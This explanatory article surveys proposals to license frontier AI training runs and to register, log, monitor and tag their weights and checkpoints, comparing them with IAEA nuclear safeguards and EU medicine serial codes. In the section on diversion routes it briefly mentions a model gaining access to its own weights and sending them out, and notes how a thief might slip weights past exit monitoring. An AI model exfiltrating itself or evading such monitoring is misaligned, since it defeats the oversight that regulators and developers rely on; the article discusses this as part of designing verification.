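# Monitoring, logging and tagging the outputs of licensed frontier AI training runs

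## What a licensed training run produces and what counts as diversion

Monitoring, logging and tagging the outputs of licensed frontier AI training runs is a proposed form of regulation. A state would require its permission for the largest AI training runs, then track what each run produced, where every copy was and who held it. A training run is the computation that sets or changes the numbers inside an AI model. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models of their time; *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) instead defines them as broad models that could have abilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. The tracking methods come mostly from controls on physical goods such as nuclear material, medicines and explosives, but here they have to work on files, which anyone who can read them can usually copy.

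"Output" below means the model files that a run produces, and "answers" means the text, code or images that a finished model generates for its users.

### What a run leaves behind

A model is a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a comparatively short program that uses them to turn a question into an answer. The weights start out random, and the model can do nothing useful (Smith, 2024, *Licensing Frontier AI Development*). Training runs huge amounts of data through the model and adjusts the weights slightly after each batch to make its next predictions less wrong. By the end, the model can write software or pass a bar exam. Anyone who has the final weights and fairly ordinary code to run them has the product of the training run.

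Regulators usually measure the size of a run in FLOP, floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic such as one multiplication. (FLOP is a count. Operations per second, with a confusingly similar abbreviation, is the speed of a chip.) A common rule of thumb for language models is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the total in FLOP, N the number of weights in use for each token, and D the number of tokens, a token being a word or a piece of one. A model with 400 billion weights, trained on 15 trillion tokens, comes to about 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is above the line of 10²⁵ in one American bill and below the line of 10²⁶ in several other proposals, so the choice of line matters a good deal.

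A frontier training run produces checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training, as well as the finished weights. Training can take several months, and Anderljung and colleagues note that companies commonly save a copy partway through to check progress. Developers also need checkpoints because runs routinely fail and have to restart from an earlier one, as Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) mention in a different context in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*. A single run can therefore leave many checkpoints. A verifier (the regulator, inspector or foreign party that checks what a developer declares) can't ignore them, because a late checkpoint may be nearly as capable as the final model and may lack the safety training that developers tend to add near the end.

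A trained model can also have descendants, which are models made from it by methods such as fine-tuning and compression. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of data, and it produces either a complete new set of weights or a small add-on file that works with the old ones. Compression makes a model cheaper to run by rounding each weight to fewer digits or dropping weights that contribute little, and the compressed version often keeps most of the original's abilities. Chinese draft export rules single out models with at least 2 trillion parameters (roughly, weights), and The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* gives Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 as an example of that size. At two bytes per weight, 2 trillion weights fill 4 terabytes, which fits on one portable drive. Rounded to half a byte each, they fill 1 terabyte. A checkpoint from which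 training can resume is much bigger, often 12 bytes per weight or more, because it also stores the running averages used to calculate the next adjustments.

A run can also generate training data. In reinforcement learning, a model tries tasks and the developer's system rewards success. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that OpenAI's reinforcement learning relies heavily on synthetic data, which is data produced by models. Such data isn't an output in the sense above, but somebody else could use it to train a model with some of the same abilities, so an inventory that covers only the weights misses something valuable.

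Engineers use a hash to identify one exact file among all these. A public formula computes this short number (256 bits in the widely used SHA-256) from the whole file, however long it is. The same file always gives the same hash, changing a single bit gives a completely different one, and nobody can work backwards from the hash to the weights. A developer can therefore give a verifier the hash of every checkpoint without handing over the checkpoints themselves. The verifier can later ask for a file and test whether it is the one the developer declared. But the hashes don't show whether the developer declared everything, and rounding the weights or training for one more step produces a file with a new hash and practically the same abilities.

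### The licence to train

Anderljung and colleagues are the usual early reference for licensing. They note that fines and other penalties come after the fact, while a licence lets the state set conditions in advance. They distinguish a licence to deploy a model widely, which resembles the approval of a new drug, from a licence to develop one, which is rarer. Their precedents for development licences are the special certificates that experimental aircraft need in the United States and the American programme for dangerous pathogens and toxins, under which most holders must register, follow handling rules, undergo security assessments and accept inspection.

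The state would want to step in during development chiefly because thieves can steal a model, and insiders can leak it, before its release. Developers also use models internally and test them on a small scale long before launch, and some models may never be meant for release. A licence for development could require security against theft, a register of incidents and a risk assessment before each new run. In Smith's example, Microsoft would hold a licence for the data centre, and OpenAI would apply for one to train a model there and need another before letting customers use it.

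The closest thing to a training licence now before a legislature is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in the US Congress in September 2026. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* reports that the bill would permanently ban AI that exceeds human abilities and set up a Department of Artificial Intelligence, and that companies would need government authorisation to develop or distribute advanced models. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, the threshold is 10²⁵ operations, adjustable every year, and nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system until the department had its staff and rules in place. Wilkins (2026), in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*, adds that developers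 would have to give the department complete access to their digital and physical infrastructure. Sanders and Casar's own summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, also calls for the department to supervise the destruction of any superintelligence, which it could do only if it knew where all the copies were.

The bill is still in committee. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, considered it unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress. Sanders plans to reintroduce it when the new Congress meets in January, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*.

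Most other proposals would impose controls at a later stage. A 2025 Senate bill, reproduced by congress.wiki, would forbid deployment of an advanced system unless its developer complied with a federal evaluation programme. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act of December 2026, which would create a full licensing regime, but for release. Representative Pramila Jayapal would license the company through a charter like a bank's, though *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) notes that this is a framework and not yet a bill.

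As far as press reports up to early December 2026 show, no country licenses training runs. China comes closest, with an October 2026 draft that would require a licence to export the weights of its largest models. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that a duty to register such exports took effect immediately. Both requirements cover where weights may go after training. New York requires large developers to register with the state, but registration is not a licence to train.

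### Objections to licensing

Some objections to licensing come from its supporters. Anderljung and colleagues concede that premature rules could entrench a poor understanding of the technology, burden safety research, and strengthen the companies already in the lead. They also warn that a regulator without enough expertise ends up depending on the firms it regulates. In 2023 they thought licensing might well be excessive for the models of the time. Smith also worries about locking in a handful of powerful companies.

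The Trump administration has a more basic objection, which is that it wants fewer barriers to American AI. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that the administration's June 2026 executive order sets up voluntary government access to new models and states that this framework does not authorise mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits.

A government could also misuse the power to refuse approval. In *Check Before Launch*, Sexton (2026) favours mandatory vetting before release but lists this risk among its drawbacks, along with delay, since new models appear within months while an agency like the US drug regulator can take years. To illustrate the risk of misuse, he cites the directive of 12 June 2026 that in effect suspended Anthropic's model Fable 5 worldwide. The directive followed another company's report of a way around the model's safeguards,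 without any systematic evaluation, and the government didn't explain why it later lifted the restrictions. Outsiders would find it even harder to check a decision to refuse a *training* licence, since there would be no model yet to test.

Ball and Ramakrishnan object instead to using training FLOP to decide which models a law covers. They don't argue against licensing as such, and they leave open how strict the rules should be. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model from 2024, beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, yet they think it would almost certainly have fallen below the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold in SB 1047, a Californian bill that the governor vetoed that year. It is also unclear what to count. The total might or might not include the computing that produced synthetic data, or count repeated work twice when a run crashes and restarts from a checkpoint. If a covered model discovers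 a better design, it is unclear whether a smaller model built on that design is covered too. They expect different states to answer these questions differently, and companies to stay just under the threshold. They propose regulating the large developer as a whole, for instance if its yearly spending on research exceeds a certain amount.

This last objection seems the most serious one for tracing. A list of licensed outputs is only as good as the rule for what belongs on it, and that rule has to settle every question about restarts and descendants. Covering the whole company would help, because the verifier could look at all of its runs before deciding which ones matter.

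Some proposed regimes are milder. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, relies on federal standards and continuous examination, with an emergency power to halt development that lapses after 72 hours unless the government goes to court. Anthropic's draft bill would require the government to go through a federal judge to block a model's release or use, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Tracing could work under either approach, since a legal duty to declare runs and copies would be enough to start a list. A licence adds leverage because the developer has to accept the record-keeping before the run starts and can lose its permission if the records turn out to be false.

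### Four routes of diversion

Diversion, a term borrowed from nuclear safeguards, here means that an output or its abilities pass to a holder or a use that the licence doesn't allow. This can happen in four ways, which call for rather different defences.

A copy of the weights can leave the place where the licence says it should stay. Smith gives the example of a rival country taking the model from a poorly secured data centre while training is still under way. An employee could also copy the weights to a drive. In principle, the model itself could gain access to its own weights and send them out, and Anthropic's draft bill lists a model's escape from its developer's control among the few grounds for blocking a model. Copying leaves the original weights in place, so nothing may be missing after a leak.

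A run can also produce a model that nobody declared. For example, a licensee, the developer with permission for a given run, could take a checkpoint from the middle of it, continue training on different data, and report only the main line. This can happen without any file leaving the site or any outsider gaining access. In the totals of computing used, the hidden branch might look much like a crash and a restart, which is one more reason to settle how restarts count. Secretly fine-tuning the finished model for a forbidden purpose also counts as diversion. Training a model that falls below the legal threshold does not, because that model never needed a licence, and if this is a problem, it is a problem with the threshold.

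Diversion also occurs when a recipient entitled to a copy passes it on, or keeps it and uses it in a way the licence prohibits. Passing a copy on has a well-known precedent. In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a language model whose weights researchers could apply to receive. Anderljung and colleagues report that within a week users had posted the weights on several websites, against the terms of distribution. This wasn't diversion in the legal sense, because there was no licence to train, but the mechanism is the same.

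Finally, a model's abilities can leak through its answers even if its weights do not. Training one model on the answers of another is called distillation. Anderljung and colleagues give the example of Alpaca, from March 2023. Researchers at Stanford University fine-tuned LLaMA on sample answers from an OpenAI model, for less than $600, in an attempt to recreate ChatGPT. They soon took Alpaca offline, but the code and instructions for repeating the work stayed public. Later research found that this method does not match the larger model's abilities, so the case is weaker evidence than the low price suggests. Still, a control on weights alone leaves this route open. For example, *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that China's draft restrictions would not cover access to Chinese models through websites, apps and programming interfaces.

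### Register, log, exits and tags

Tracing comes down to four jobs. The first is to keep a register, the official list of declared models and copies with their holders and locations. It won't stop a thief. It gives the verifier something to compare a discovery with, and its main use is against undeclared models and careless or dishonest recipients: a model that turns up in an inspection and isn't on the list needs explaining, and so does a copy that its listed holder can't produce. (The holder who gave away a duplicate can still produce the original, of course. With uranium that trick doesn't work.)

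A log is a time-ordered record of what the developer did during the run, kept so that later changes to it can be detected. It should cover which chips ran when, which data went in, when training stopped and restarted, and which checkpoints came out. It helps the verifier find undeclared models. If the log shows forty checkpoints and the register lists thirty-eight, or if thousands of chips were busy for a week that no declared run accounts for, the verifier knows what to ask about. This only works at sites the verifier knows of. A secret data centre provides no log to inspect, so the verifier has to find secret runs there by counting chips and watching power use.

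Monitoring what leaves the data centre, over the network or through the door, is meant to catch stolen copies of the model. Their size makes them easier to notice, since four terabytes take about nine hours to send at one gigabit per second, although a patient thief can compress the file or send it in pieces. Distillation is harder to catch this way because the model's answers leave through the same connections all day, in small amounts, to paying customers. Detecting it requires monitoring which customers are asking questions, how many they ask, and whether the questions look like an attempt to collect training data.

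Verifiers use tags to identify a model once it has turned up somewhere. A tag is any mark or record that identifies an item. For a model, it may be a signature that travels with the file, a watermark that the developer has hidden in the weights, or a fingerprint, which is a recognisable trait that nobody added. If a tag survives fine-tuning and rounding, the verifier can recognise a stolen copy even when its hash no longer matches. If each recipient gets a copy with a different mark, the verifier can also trace a file posted online to one of them, which makes tags the natural answer to a leak like LLaMA's. Developers can also watermark a model's answers, in the hope that some trace will show up in a model that somebody else has trained on them.

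## How nuclear material is counted, sealed and watched

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) runs what is probably the most thorough tracing system for any dangerous good. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970, countries without nuclear weapons must accept IAEA checks, called safeguards, that all their uranium and plutonium stays in peaceful use. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari report in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* that the IAEA carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year across more than 1,300 facilities. Stock lists serve as a register, operating records as a log, gate monitors as exit monitoring, and numbered seals as tags. The IAEA relies mainly on the accounts of material and uses the other measures to fill gaps in them.

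### The accounts

Nuclear material is accounted for by material balance area, which can be a whole plant or part of one. In its safeguards glossary, the IAEA (2022) requires that the operator be able to determine how much material enters and leaves each area and, when necessary, how much is inside. A storeroom for finished fuel might be one area and the production line next door another. The operator records every batch, with plutonium in grams and natural uranium in kilograms, and also has to write off losses from radioactive decay. Plutonium-241, for example, has a half-life of about 14 years, so a can of plutonium slowly loses part of its contents even if no one touches it.

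When material arrives, leaves, forms in a reactor or becomes waste, the country sends the IAEA an inventory change report within 30 days of the end of the month. The IAEA (2017) reporting format has fields for the date, the type of change, the measurement point and the physical and chemical form of the batch. The IAEA then matches each shipment with the receipt the recipient reports. If a consignment leaves one plant and never reaches the next, the shipment has no matching receipt.

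The books only show what ought to be there. So the operator periodically measures everything in the area, typically once a year. The country sends the result as a physical inventory listing, with every batch listed separately, attached to a material balance report that sets the count against the books. The difference is

MUF = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock

where MUF stands for material unaccounted for. If an area opens the year with 100 kg, receives 50 kg, ships 60 kg and holds 88 kg at the final count, its MUF is 2 kg.

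MUF should be zero in an area that holds only whole objects, such as fuel assemblies, and any other figure means someone has made a mistake or taken something. It is hardly ever zero in an area that handles powder or liquid, because every term in the formula is measured, and every measurement is slightly off. MUF can even be negative, when the measured stock is larger than the records show.

### What the inspectors measure for themselves

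The party that might divert the material also writes the books, so the IAEA's inspectors take their own measurements. They weigh containers, count the neutrons and gamma rays coming out of them, and take small samples for chemical analysis at the IAEA's laboratory in Seibersdorf, near Vienna. They can't do this for every container in a large store, so they pick some at random. The basic formula for how many is

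n = N × (1 − β^(1/D))

where n is the number of containers to measure, N the number in the store, β the accepted probability of missing a theft, and D the smallest number of containers that a thief would have to empty to get the amount of concern.

Suppose that a store holds 1,000 cans with 2 kg of plutonium each and the amount of concern is 8 kg. The thief has to empty four cans. For a 90% chance of picking at least one of the four, the inspectors must measure 438 cans. For a 50% chance they need 160, and for a 20% chance only 55. (The IAEA uses all three levels, depending on the situation.)

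The thief could also take 80 grams from each of 100 cans. Inspectors would then have a 90% chance of measuring at least one tampered can with 23 measurements, but they would need an instrument precise enough to detect a 4% shortage. They therefore use many quick measurements to find empty cans and a few precise ones to find cans with small amounts missing.

Sampling can catch a diverter whose records no longer match the material, but not one who removes plutonium and adjusts the records to match. Each can then holds the amount on its label, and the operator blames measurement error for the shortfall in the balance. The IAEA calls this "diversion into MUF" (material unaccounted for). The operator can also shrink the shortfall by overstating how much plutonium went out with the waste, which is why inspectors want to verify waste figures too. Inspectors then have to detect the diversion from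 whatever shortfall remains, using statistics to judge whether measurement error could explain it.

### How large a loss has to be before it shows

The IAEA measures losses against the significant quantity, the approximate amount of nuclear material for which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive ...". For plutonium this is 8 kg. The figure includes what a bomb-maker would lose in processing, so it differs from the critical mass.

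Inspectors also have to detect a loss before the missing material could be made into a bomb. The IAEA estimates how long a country would need to turn each type of material into metal bomb parts, assuming the country has already built the facilities and practised with substitutes. In the 2001 edition of its glossary, the IAEA sets matching goals for how soon inspectors should detect a diversion. These goals apply where the agency has not concluded that the country is free of undeclared nuclear material and activities.

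| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make bomb parts | Detection goal (2001) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium metal | 8 kg | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| Pure plutonium compounds | 8 kg | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| Plutonium in spent fuel | 8 kg | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Highly enriched uranium metal | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

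The goals for metal allow more time than the estimates they are based on, so a well-prepared country could finish its bomb parts before the month was up. The agency has since moved towards setting its objectives country by country.

The quantity goal is harder to meet than it appears from the table. Suppose a plant extracts 8,000 kg of plutonium a year from spent reactor fuel, which is called reprocessing. The IAEA expects an uncertainty of 1% when such a plant closes its balance, a figure that goes back to operating experience in the 1970s. For a year's throughput, one standard deviation is therefore 80 kg. Even if nobody steals anything, MUF will differ from zero by more than 80 kg, in either direction, in about one year out of three.

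The inspectors have to choose a value of MUF that triggers an alarm. If they accept a false alarm in 5% of honest years, a normal distribution puts the trigger at 1.645 standard deviations, or about 132 kg. Now suppose that someone does take plutonium. The theft moves the whole distribution upwards by the stolen amount, and measurement error can still push the result back below the trigger. To keep the chance of a miss down to 5%, the stolen amount has to exceed the trigger by another 1.645 standard deviations. The smallest loss that the plant can reliably detect is therefore

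(1.645 + 1.645) × 80 kg ≈ 3.3 × 80 kg = 264 kg

or 33 significant quantities. A theft of just 8 kg would set off the alarm about 6% of the time, which is hardly more than the 5% with no theft at all. And the IAEA now gives 1% as a typical false-alarm rate, which would raise the detectable loss to about 318 kg.

A government could not safely take 200 kg from such a plant. Even at 132 kg, it would have an even chance of being caught by the balance alone, and it can't know in advance which way the measurement errors will fall. A 50% risk may be plenty to deter it. But nobody can use the annual balance of a plant this size to rule out a loss of 8 kg.

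### Shorter periods, seals and cameras

One remedy is to close the balance more often. With monthly balances, the imaginary plant would process 667 kg per period, so one standard deviation would fall to about 6.7 kg and the smallest reliably detectable loss to 22 kg. Weekly balances would lower the detectable loss to about 5 kg, less than a significant quantity.

This calculation is too optimistic, partly because it assumes that the error shrinks along with the throughput. At every closing, somebody has to measure or estimate the plutonium in tanks and pipes, and that error is as large after a week as after a year. Testing more often also produces more false alarms. Twelve independent tests, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, give a 46% chance of at least one false alarm a year, so inspectors have to set each trigger higher, which raises the monthly figure to nearly 29 kg. Some errors also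 repeat. If an instrument always reads 1% low, the monthly errors add up to 80 kg over the year instead of cancelling out, and they can conceal the theft of a little plutonium each month. Shorter periods are much better at revealing a sudden theft than a slow one. To detect slow thefts, the IAEA also tracks the running total of MUF over several periods.

In what the IAEA calls near real time accountancy, the operator keeps detailed data on every item, including the uncertainty of each measurement, and shares the data almost immediately. When material inside a machine cannot be measured, the operator estimates it by a documented method.

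Seals and cameras reduce the need to measure the same material twice. If an inspector measures a drum and seals it, an intact seal at the next visit means that the earlier measurement still holds. A passive seal may be a loop of wire or optical fibre with a unique number and pattern on the seal's body. An active seal has a battery and electronics that keep a cryptographically protected record of every opening and closing. Both kinds make it hard to open a container without leaving evidence, but neither can stop someone with bolt cutters. The inspector also has to check the container itself, since a thief might cut through the back and leave the seal intact.

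At the imaginary plant, inspectors would count sealed objects in the product store and expect a MUF of zero, so statistical uncertainty would remain only in the part of the plant where plutonium is still in solution or powder. Cameras monitor that part when no inspector is there, and radiation detectors at the openings register nuclear material going out. Someone who hid a diversion from the weight measurements would still have to get 8 kg of plutonium past the cameras and detectors. Many of these devices send their data directly to the IAEA. Andersson Sundén and colleagues found that international inspectorates use remote monitoring at eight to nine times the rate of countries that inspect each other.

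Seals and cameras can't show how much material is missing, or whether any is. Somebody may break a seal by accident, or a camera may fail. When that happens, the IAEA measures the material again and compares the result with the accounts to find out. The accounts in turn depend on the seals for their precision.

The IAEA normally gives at least 24 hours' notice for a routine inspection of a plant with plutonium, and a week at less sensitive sites, though it may make some routine visits without warning. Operators of fuel factories regularly send data on their stocks and shipments to a secure electronic mailbox, and inspectors arrive at short notice on randomly chosen dates to check the data against what is there. Because the operators have already submitted their figures, they can't adjust them after hearing that inspectors are coming. Inspectors can also visit two plants at the same time to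 keep a country from filling a gap at one with plutonium borrowed from the other.

The IAEA may do only a limited amount of inspecting. For a plant with plutonium, the yearly limit in inspector-days is 30 times the square root of its stock, throughput or potential production in kilograms, whichever is largest. If throughput is the largest, the limit for the imaginary plant is about 2,700 inspector-days a year, enough to keep an inspector there around the clock. On routine visits, though, inspectors may go only to strategic points that the country and the IAEA have agreed on in advance.

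### Seventy kilograms of dust at Tokai

The Independent's *Japan's missing plutonium* reported that 70 kg of plutonium, enough for nine atomic bombs, was unaccounted for at a plant in Japan's Tokai nuclear complex, north-east of Tokyo. The plant made reactor fuel containing plutonium. In 1994 the Nuclear Control Institute, a non-proliferation group in Washington, asked the US State Department to seek the plant's shutdown.

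On 10 May, Japanese officials admitted the discrepancy. They said the plutonium had collected as dust inside 17 glove boxes on the production line, according to Nuclear Monitor's *PU no longer unaccounted for?* (1994). Glove boxes are sealed chambers with windows and built-in gloves that let workers handle the material inside. A spokesman for the operator admitted that the company had never expected so much plutonium to stick inside them.

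The IAEA's term for such material is hold-up. It can sit in filters, in pipes and on the walls of machines, and some of it comes out only when workers dismantle the plant. Operators mostly estimate it with models of their equipment, and these estimates are less certain than ordinary measurements. Even if an operator's explanation is honest, the error in the estimate can be more than a significant quantity, as it would be if an estimate of 70 kg of dust were off by 12%.

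The Christian Science Monitor's *Japan Seeks To Dispel Any Notion Of Plutonium Discrepancy* quotes a Dr Takagi, who thought Japan had probably not diverted any plutonium. But he pointed out that other countries could suspect it had if the IAEA couldn't establish exactly where the plutonium was. This was awkward because Japan was pressing North Korea to account for its own material at the time. Ten years later, the public figures were still hard to interpret. The 2004 inventory showed a 9 kg decrease at the fuel plant under a heading that combined several causes. CNIC, a Japanese citizens' group that follows nuclear policy, complains in *Data* that readers couldn't tell how much of this was material unaccounted for.

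A second discrepancy emerged at the neighbouring Tokai reprocessing plant. In January 2003 the government announced that the plant had extracted about 6,890 kg of plutonium since 1977, 206 kg less than expected from the spent fuel it had processed. An official quoted by Dawn attributed most of the gap to poor measurement and miscalculation. In April the government revised the shortfall down to 59 kg, as The Japan Times' *Tokai plutonium removal figures revised* (2003) reports, and blamed a computational error for the earlier figure.

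The IAEA's director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, remained confident that nobody had diverted any material. UN News' *Nuclear material in Japan incorrectly measured in past, IAEA confirms* explains that the agency had been inspecting the plant since 1977 but agreed with Japan only in 1996 to sample the highly radioactive liquid waste in its tanks, though waste is one of the places where plutonium can go unrecorded. The final shortfall is less than 1% of everything the plant had extracted, which is respectable for reprocessing, but it is more than seven significant quantities. ElBaradei's confidence can't have come from the balance alone, and makes sense only together with the sampling, the years of inspection and the absence of any other sign that plutonium had left.

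### Iraq and the places nobody declared

In Iraq before 1991, unlike at Tokai, the inspectors did not know where to look. Iraq was a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and IAEA inspectors regularly checked its declared reactor fuel at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, and found none missing. After the Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave the inspectors much wider powers, and they discovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium for weapons. It included electromagnetic separators, machines that use magnets to sort uranium atoms by weight, at Tarmiya, which Iraq had never declared as a nuclear site. In June 1991, Iraqi guards fired warning shots when inspectors tried to photograph trucks carrying the machines away. Some of the secret work had taken place at Tuwaitha, in buildings the inspectors did not routinely visit.

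The programme used uranium outside the accounts that the inspectors were balancing, so better scales would not have helped. Balancing the accounts can show that the declared figures are correct, but not that all the material was declared.

The fault lay partly in the law and partly in how the IAEA applied it. The agency's standard agreement already covered all nuclear material in a country's peaceful activities, declared or not, and allowed special inspections at additional locations if the country's information was inadequate. But in its routine work, the agency concentrated on declared material at declared facilities. The IAEA says its approach changed in the 1990s, after the discovery of undeclared material and activities in some countries with full agreements. A reform programme begun in 1993 led to the Model Additional Protocol of 1997, an extra agreement that each country can choose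 to accept.

A country with an Additional Protocol has to declare its research on the nuclear fuel cycle, the buildings on its nuclear sites, its manufacture of nuclear-related equipment and its exports of specified equipment, as well as its uranium and plutonium. Inspectors can ask to see places outside the ordinary accounts, usually with 24 hours' notice, or two hours' notice for another building on a site they are already visiting. They can use this access to look for undeclared material and resolve inconsistencies, but not to check every declaration systematically.

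Inspectors also wipe surfaces with very clean cotton cloths, which laboratories test for traces of uranium and plutonium. The make-up of a few particles can reveal that somebody enriched uranium in a room where the country declared no such work. Satellite images, trade statistics and scientific papers help the IAEA decide which rooms to wipe.

With all this, the agency can conclude that *all* nuclear material in a country remains in peaceful activities, which it calls the broader conclusion. It had done so for 74 countries at the end of 2022, according to Hiroshima for Peace's *Hiroshima Report 2024(2) IAEA Safeguards Applied to the NPT NNWS* (2024). For countries without the Protocol, it vouches only for what they have declared. Hiroshima for Peace counts 45 such countries in an earlier year.

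The five countries that the treaty recognises as nuclear-weapon states are under even lighter rules. The IAEA checks selected facilities there, and Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* quotes the agency's finding that the material had remained in peaceful use "or had been withdrawn from safeguards as provided for in the agreements". Because these countries can withdraw material, safeguards serve more to demonstrate peaceful use than to constrain them.

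### What the accounting takes for granted

The balance formula works because nuclear material appears or vanishes only through decay and reactions in a reactor, which physicists can calculate. Otherwise, a kilogram that entered a plant is either still inside or has left. A thief who takes 8 kg of plutonium leaves the owner with 8 kg less. If theft didn't reduce the owner's stock, a MUF of zero would not be evidence that nothing was stolen, and a seal would protect only against theft of the one container it was on.

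Plutonium is also unusually easy to measure. It gives off heat, neutrons and gamma rays, so an inspector with the right instrument can estimate how much is in a closed can. Even the dust in the Tokai glove boxes could be found and roughly weighed. Inspectors count plutonium by weight, and 8 kg counts the same in every country, so they don't have to judge what somebody could do with a particular can.

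Bomb material is also hard to make. It takes either reactors and reprocessing plants or enrichment plants, with specialised equipment that few companies make. This limits the number of places to watch and leaves many ways to detect a secret programme, such as through an export licence or a particle picked up on a cotton cloth. Iraq hid such a programme for years, but it needed buildings full of heavy machines, which inspectors found once they could go where they liked. Computing hardware comes closest to having these properties among the things that go into an AI model, which is why some proposals would account for hours of chip use rather than model files.

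## Serial numbers and chemical markers on medicines, opioids, tobacco and explosives

Inspectors can weigh and seal plutonium partly because there isn't much of it. European pharmacies and hospitals handle about 10 billion packs of medicine a year, according to EMVO (2025), which runs the EU's system for checking them. Nobody could draw up a material balance for goods on that scale, so governments use cheaper methods, making companies print a different code on every pack, report every shipment, or mix a marker into the product.

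### One pack from factory to pharmacy

The EU adopted its Falsified Medicines Directive in 2011 to keep fakes out of legal pharmacies. The directive defines a falsified medicine as one that misrepresents its identity, source or history. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2016/161* (2016) sets out the detailed rules, which have applied since February 2019. With few exceptions, each pack of prescription medicine must have a seal that shows whether it has been opened and a unique square barcode.

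The barcode contains a product code, a serial number of up to 20 characters, the batch number and the expiry date. The manufacturer generates the serial numbers with a randomising algorithm, so a forger has less than one chance in 10,000 of guessing a valid one. Before the pack goes on sale, the company with the marketing authorisation uploads the code, usually to a central hub that sends it to the database of every country where the company intends to sell the pack.

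The pack may then travel through a wholesaler without anyone scanning it. Wholesalers have to check only packs that customers return and packs bought from another wholesaler who has no contract with the authorisation holder, because past fakes tended to enter the trade at these points.

At the counter, the pharmacist inspects the closure and scans the barcode. The national database must respond within 300 milliseconds in at least 95% of cases. If the code is in the database and active, the pharmacist can hand over the medicine, and the same scan makes the code inactive, which the regulation calls decommissioning. If the code isn't in the database, the hub forwards the query to the countries where the company meant to sell the pack. If the query finds no active code there either, the pharmacist sees an alert on the screen and must keep the pack and inform the authorities. They can look up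 every earlier operation on that code and who performed it.

Random serial numbers make it hard to invent a valid code, but a forger with one genuine pack can still print its barcode on a thousand fake boxes. The European Commission explains in the regulation's preamble that decommissioning deals with this, because once a pharmacist has checked out one pack, no other pack with the same code can pass. If every pharmacy scans, at most one of the 1,001 packs, genuine or fake, reaches a patient without an alert.

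The alert goes off at the second pack, though, and the second pack isn't necessarily the fake. If the fake reaches a counter first, its scan succeeds, and the alert comes later, over the genuine box. Both pharmacies also have to scan. Suppose that pharmacies check out a share *d* of all packs, independently of each other, and that one fake shares its code with one genuine pack. Then

chance of an alert = d²

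chance of stopping the fake = d² / 2

if either pack is equally likely to come first. With 90% of packs checked out, an alert appears in 81% of cases and stops the fake in about 40%. With 74%, the figures are 55% and 27%. (A forger who knew which pharmacies don't scan would do better than these averages.) Printing the same code on more boxes makes discovery more likely, so a careful forger needs a fresh genuine code for every fake.

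In October 2023, copied codes turned up on pens with German labels that supposedly contained the diabetes medicine Ozempic. The European Medicines Agency's *EMA alerts EU patients and healthcare professionals to reports of falsified Ozempic* explains that the packs carried batch numbers, barcodes and serial numbers from genuine packs, but the serial numbers showed as inactive when scanned. The pens had come from wholesalers in Austria and Germany, and the agency had no evidence that a legal pharmacy had dispensed any. EDQM's *OMCL confirms falsification of Ozempic® batches* reports that a laboratory found suspected pens contained insulin glulisine, a fast-acting insulin that can be very dangerous for someone who injects it to lose weight.

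### False alarms and packs nobody scanned

In the Ozempic case the system worked as designed, but its overall results are harder to interpret. The European Commission's *Trends in the falsification of medicinal products* (2024) found that in September 2023 pharmacies and hospitals failed to check out 26% of the packs they dispensed. Some pharmacists admitted skipping the scan because it raised so many apparently false alerts, which held up the queue and annoyed patients. Hospital pharmacies objected to scanning large deliveries one box at a time. The checkout rate has since improved, reaching 90.01% in December 2025 according to *EMVO and EMVS Update*, a presentation by Queirós for the same organisation that supplied the pack count.

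She also gives an alert rate of 0.08%. The system handles about 14 billion transactions a year, so if that rate applies to all of them, it produces around 11 million alerts a year. The European Medicines Agency recorded 11 confirmed falsifications between 2019 and the Commission's report in mid-2024. There were probably more, because that count covers only medicines with an EU-wide authorisation, but almost every alert still has an innocent cause. The Commission names wrongly uploaded data, faulty scanners and pharmacists checking out the same pack twice.

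In the system's early years, the authorities let pharmacists dispense a pack that had raised an alert if they had examined the packaging carefully. Six countries still allowed this in March 2024. It was a sensible way to keep patients supplied with medicine, but pharmacists would have dispensed a good forgery with a copied code even though the system had flagged it.

The low number of confirmed fakes is not enough to tell whether the codes work. The medicines agency recorded 30 *potential* cases from 2011 to 2016, which is not comparable with a count of confirmed ones, and it kept no separate records of falsifications before the regulation. Every national authority that answered the Commission's survey thought its legal supply chain had already been safe. The Commission argues that the codes make it harder to bring illegal products into legal pharmacies. That seems likely, but there may also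 be few fakes in pharmacies because there were never many.

The European system can't track where a pack is, either. An official who looks up an active code learns that no pharmacist has checked out the pack, but not which warehouse it is in. Some manufacturers and authorities would like to add location data, partly to manage shortages.

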